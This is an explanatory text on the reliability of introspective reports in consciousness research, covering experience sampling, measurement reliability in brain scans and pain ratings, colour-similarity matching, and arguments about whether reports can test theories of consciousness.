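The experiences people have in laboratories may not be much like those they have elsewhere. In experience sampling, a phone or beeper goes off at random times as people go about their day, and they record what they were experiencing just before. In a 2010 study by Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert, 2,250 adults answered questions on their phones and reported that their minds were wandering in 46.9% of the samples.

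A researcher can't repeat Ana's Tuesday afternoon, but can phone her at another random sample of moments from her afternoons. The proportion of moments when she is thinking about something other than what she is doing, for example, should be the same in both samples. Because she doesn't know when the phone will ring, she is also less likely to be observing herself already when it does.

Russell Hurlburt's version adds a detailed interview about each sample within a day. In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt described ten samples from each of 30 students. About a quarter included inner speech and about a third included visual images. In 22% the students reported what Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking, a definite thought without words, images or any other symbols. This result supports Bühler to some extent, because the students were not psychologists with a theory to defend. But the interviewers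 knew what they were looking for, and a faint image that a student failed to notice would still have gone unrecorded.

### What low reliability does to a correlation

Suppose a neuroscientist wants to know whether people who feel more pain from the same pulse also have more activity in the insula. She measures both in a hundred people and calculates the correlation. The correlation she finds depends on how reliable the two measures are, as well as on how pain and insula activity are related.

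One common definition of reliability is

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within a person from one test to the next).

If people's usual ratings have a standard deviation of 12 points, and each person's ratings vary from test to test with a standard deviation of 6, the reliability is 144/(144 + 36) = 0.8. In a group of people who are more alike, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the same variation from test to test gives 24/(24 + 36) = 0.4. By convention, psychologists call values below 0.4 poor and values of 0.75 or more excellent. A reliability of 0.4 may therefore mean that the measure is erratic or that the people hardly differ.

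Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how unreliability weakens a correlation:

expected observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose that the true correlation between the brain activity and the feeling is 0.5, and that the reliabilities are 0.4 for the brain measure and 0.8 for the ratings. The neuroscientist should expect to observe

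0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.5 × 0.57 ≈ 0.28.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual level of significance, she needs about 29 people if the correlation is 0.5 and about 96 if it is 0.28. If it is 0.28 and she tests only 30 people, she will probably miss it, and she might wrongly conclude that this feeling has little to do with the insula.

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. Drowsiness in the scanner may lower both Ana's rating and her brain's response, and the observed correlation can then be too high instead of too low.

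### How reliable brain scans and pain ratings are

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments in which 1,008 participants had done the same task in the scanner twice, such as looking at emotional faces or remembering letters. The average reliability of the measured brain activity was 0.397. They then analysed new data from 65 people who had done 11 common tasks. In the brain areas that each task was supposed to engage, reliability ranged from 0.067 to 0.485.

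Reliability has been lower in children. James Kennedy and colleagues (2022) used a large American study that scans children from the age of nine or ten. The average reliability was 0.088 within a single session and 0.072 between sessions two years apart. It was about 2.5 times higher in the children who moved their heads least than in those who moved most, but still poor.

These figures are less damaging to the claim that feelings depend on the brain than they seem. A task can repeatedly activate the same area in almost everyone and still have low reliability, because people differ little in how strongly they respond. Craig Hedge and colleagues made this point about behavioural tests in 2018. Researchers tend to choose tasks that affect everybody in the same way, which makes the tasks poor measures of differences between people. So the low values count mainly against studies that correlate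 differences between people's brains with differences between their minds.

Philip Kragel and colleagues, including Wager, replied to Elliott in 2021 that scans can be highly reliable if researchers use more data and look at patterns across many areas instead of the average activity in one. The pattern for painful heat that Wager's team published in 2013 provides evidence for this. Xiaochun Han and colleagues (2022) tested that pattern in 295 people from eight studies and in two further groups. The table compares their results with those of Janelle Letzen and colleagues (2014), who gave 22 healthy people painful heat in three runs of the same experiment.

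| Measure | People | Retest | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain ratings (Letzen) | 22 | Three runs | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Activity in the insula and cingulate cortex (Letzen) | 22 | Three runs | 0.32 to 0.88, average 0.71 |
| Brain pattern for pain (Han) | 295 | Same day, about 70 trials each | 0.84 |
| Brain pattern for pain (Han) | 29 | Five days, 30 trials each | 0.74 |
| Brain pattern for pain (Han) | 40 | One month, 5 trials each | 0.46 |

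It looks as though the reliability of the brain pattern declines over time, but the number of trials declines too. A standard formula, which Spearman and William Brown published in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of *k* trials when a single trial has reliability *r*:

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

A reliability of 0.84 with 70 trials implies about 0.07 for a single trial. From this, the formula predicts 0.69 for 30 trials and 0.27 for 5, so the measured values of 0.74 and 0.46 are higher than expected even without any delay. The groups differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the smaller number of trials is enough to explain the decline.

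Han and colleagues also compared the brain pattern with people's reports of pain. It tracked changes in one person's pain from trial to trial very well (effect size 1.45 standard deviations) but differences between people only moderately (0.49). If Ana's brain pattern is stronger for the second pulse than for the first, the second pulse probably hurt her more. If her pattern is stronger than her neighbour's, that is much weaker evidence that she is in more pain than he is. Some of the difference may come from brain shape or blood supply, and some from how they use the scale.

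The ratings in Letzen's study were more reliable than the brain scans. But reliable ratings can still be inaccurate, since someone who always exaggerates by 20 points will get an excellent reliability score. Ratings may also match because people remember the number they gave last time.

### Matching colours without assuming that they match

For *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), Genji Kawakita and colleagues asked people to rate how similar pairs of colours looked, using 93 colours. They then used a computer program to compare two sets of ratings without labels showing which colour was which. The usual method, checking whether two groups gave the same pairs similar ratings, assumes that one group's red corresponds to the other's, which is what the study was meant to test.

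Such a program can work as follows. Suppose that one group judges red and orange to be 2 units apart, orange and blue 6, and red and blue 7. The other group judges three unlabelled colours, placing X and Y 7 units apart, Y and Z 2, and X and Z 6. The only matching that preserves all the distances makes X blue, Y red and Z orange.

With 93 colours and imperfect data no matching is exact, so the program looks for the best one. Let D(i, j) be how different colours i and j look to the first group, and D′(k, l) the same for colours k and l in the second. Let G(i, k) be how strongly the program matches i with k. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

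Σ [D(i, j) − D′(k, l)]² G(i, k) G(j, l),

taken over all i, j, k and l.

The program correctly matched colours between groups of people with typical colour vision, pairing one group's red with the other's. It could not match the colours of people with typical vision to those of colour-blind people. The correct matching is fairly good evidence against some versions of the inverted spectrum. If exchanging red and green left every similarity unchanged, the correct and reversed matchings would have fit equally well. The structure of colour similarities apparently has few or no hidden symmetries.

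But the results are for groups. The 93 colours make 4,278 pairs, too many for one person to judge, so the team had to pool ratings. Pooled ratings wouldn't reveal the few men who might have swapped pigments in their cones. The matching also leaves open the possibility that two people's colours are related to one another in the same way but look different. Ruling that out would require assuming that a colour's relations to other colours determine how it looks. Some supporters of this research accept that claim, but the matching doesn't establish it.

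### What people get wrong about their own minds

All of these methods depend on what people say about themselves, and there is good evidence that these reports are often wrong. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, so position clearly made a difference. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the researchers suggested it.

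These shoppers were wrong about why they had made a choice, not about what they felt. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know things about their own sensations and emotions that observers don't. So their findings give us reason to doubt Ana if she says her tooth hurts *because* she slept badly, but not if she says it hurts.

Better questions may make people's reports about their choices more accurate. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and Lars Hall in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain the choice. Most failed to notice, and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated this in 2013, but for some of the choices an interviewer first helped people to recall step by step how they had chosen. For those choices, people noticed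 the swap 80% of the time. The interviews may have made them look at the photographs more carefully or remember them better, which isn't quite the same as observing a past decision. Still, the result shows that the accuracy of a report depends a good deal on how people are questioned.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Eric Schwitzgebel makes the more radical claim that people are often wrong about their present experience. Many believe that they see most of the scene in front of them clearly. But if they keep their eyes on one point and bring a playing card in from the side, they can't tell which card it is until it is almost straight ahead. He also asks whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond any images and inner speech. Thoughtful people still disagree about this, as Külpe and Titchener did. Either their minds differ greatly or many of them are wrong about something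 that goes on in them all the time.

Schwitzgebel's examples support different conclusions. People who try the card trick correct their mistake by looking again under better conditions, as scientists do with other observations. His question about thinking is more troublesome because no similar test exists for it. He grants that it is harder to be wrong about a severe pain or the colour of something straight ahead, though he warns against treating these as typical. Ana's report that her tooth hurts badly is about as reliable as such reports can be. Her report that the ache is "a 52" is less reliable, and her opinion about whether her wish for a dentist has a feel of its own is less reliable still.

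### The case for first-person experiments

Alvin Goldman's *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* (1997) addresses the objection that introspection can't be a scientific method because it isn't public. Goldman observes that cognitive scientists rely on introspective reports anyway. For example, people with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, although they can often guess correctly what is there. Their reports are the main evidence neurologists have that these people lack visual experience in that area. Goldman concludes that scientists should give up the requirement that all evidence come from public methods.

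He also rejects a weaker requirement, that public methods must at least show introspection to be reliable. It is hard to see how they could, since researchers need to know what people experience before they can check whether the reports are right. We can't check memory as a whole without relying on memory either, yet nobody concludes that historians and physicists should do without it. We can check some memories against others, and we can do much the same with introspective reports.

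Brentyn Ramm's *First-Person Experiments* (2018) describes how to run good first-person experiments, in which a person changes one condition, keeps the others fixed and judges how the experience changes. His examples include the blind spot, which Edme Mariotte discovered in the 1660s. Anyone can find it by closing the left eye, holding both thumbs up together at arm's length, staring at the left thumb and slowly moving the other to the right. When the thumbs are about 15 centimetres apart, the tip of the right thumb disappears.

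The blind-spot experiment meets Wundt's requirements. The observer decides when to begin, can give it full attention, and can repeat it as often as he likes. He can also vary the distance, try the other eye or use a coin instead of a thumb. People who did not know they had a blind spot agree about where it is, and anatomists have found no light-sensitive cells in the corresponding part of the retina.

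The blind spot is easy to study because an experimenter can also check it by asking people to name objects there. No such check exists for whether red looks the same to two people or whether a thought came without images. Ramm's method can still help by finding conditions that reliably change the reports. But if the reports don't change, or change differently in different laboratories, psychologists have no better way to settle the question than Titchener and Külpe had. At most, then, first-person experiments give good evidence about experiences that people can produce at will and vary one condition at a time.

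### When a theory's predictions and people's reports are too independent

Even if reports are reliable, it is not obvious that they can test a theory of consciousness. In *Falsification and consciousness* (2021), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel describe such a test. Scientists infer an experience, inf(r), from a person's report *r* or some other behaviour. The theory predicts an experience, pred(b), from measurements *b* of the brain. The theory fails if inf(r) and pred(b) do not match.

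Now suppose that the two sets of data are independent, so that someone could change *b* without changing *r*. The argument runs like this:

1. There are two systems with the same reports, r, but with different internal measurements, b and b′.
2. The theory predicts different experiences for them, so pred(b) ≠ pred(b′).
3. Scientists infer the same experience, inf(r), for both.
4. So inf(r) fails to match at least one of the predictions, and the theory is false.

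Integrated information theory implies that a network must contain loops to be conscious. But for any network with loops, an engineer could in principle build one without loops that responds to every input in the same way over a limited running time. If the first outputs "That hurts", so does the second. The theory predicts that only the first has experiences, but their reports give the same evidence for both.

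A theory is also untestable if its predictions depend strictly on people's reports. If a theory says that being in pain *is* being disposed to report pain, for example, its predictions rest on the same data that scientists use to infer who is in pain, so the two always match and no experiment could count against it. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that a theory is testable only if its predictions and people's reports are neither wholly independent nor strictly dependent. Their argument is based on how scientists use reports, whereas the argument Kleiner made with Hartmann relied on the causal closure of physics.

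Supporters of integrated information theory can reject line 3 by saying that the network without loops is not in pain and that its report is false. Scientists need not trust reports equally from every system that can produce them. We trust Ana's reports partly because she is built like us, which isn't true of a system engineered to copy her behaviour. Kleiner and Hoel can answer that this protects the theory by discarding the evidence against it. Their answer has some force, because the theory itself would be the main reason for treating the two systems differently. But it shows only that reports can't settle what happens in systems so unlike the people whose reports scientists learned to trust, not that the theory has been refuted.

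The brain produces people's reports, so its activity is seldom wholly independent of them, but the two aren't strictly dependent either. Experimenters can therefore still test predictions like those the Cogitate team tested. They can also investigate how much of the activity comes from reporting an experience rather than having it. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed each of a person's eyes a different moving pattern. People in this situation see the two patterns alternately, and their eye movements and pupil size reveal which one they are seeing. The frontal areas were much less active when people only watched than when they pressed a button at each switch. So some of the activity that earlier researchers had associated with the change in experience probably had to do with reporting it. Frässle's team could leave out the button only because the eye signals had already matched the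 same people's reports.
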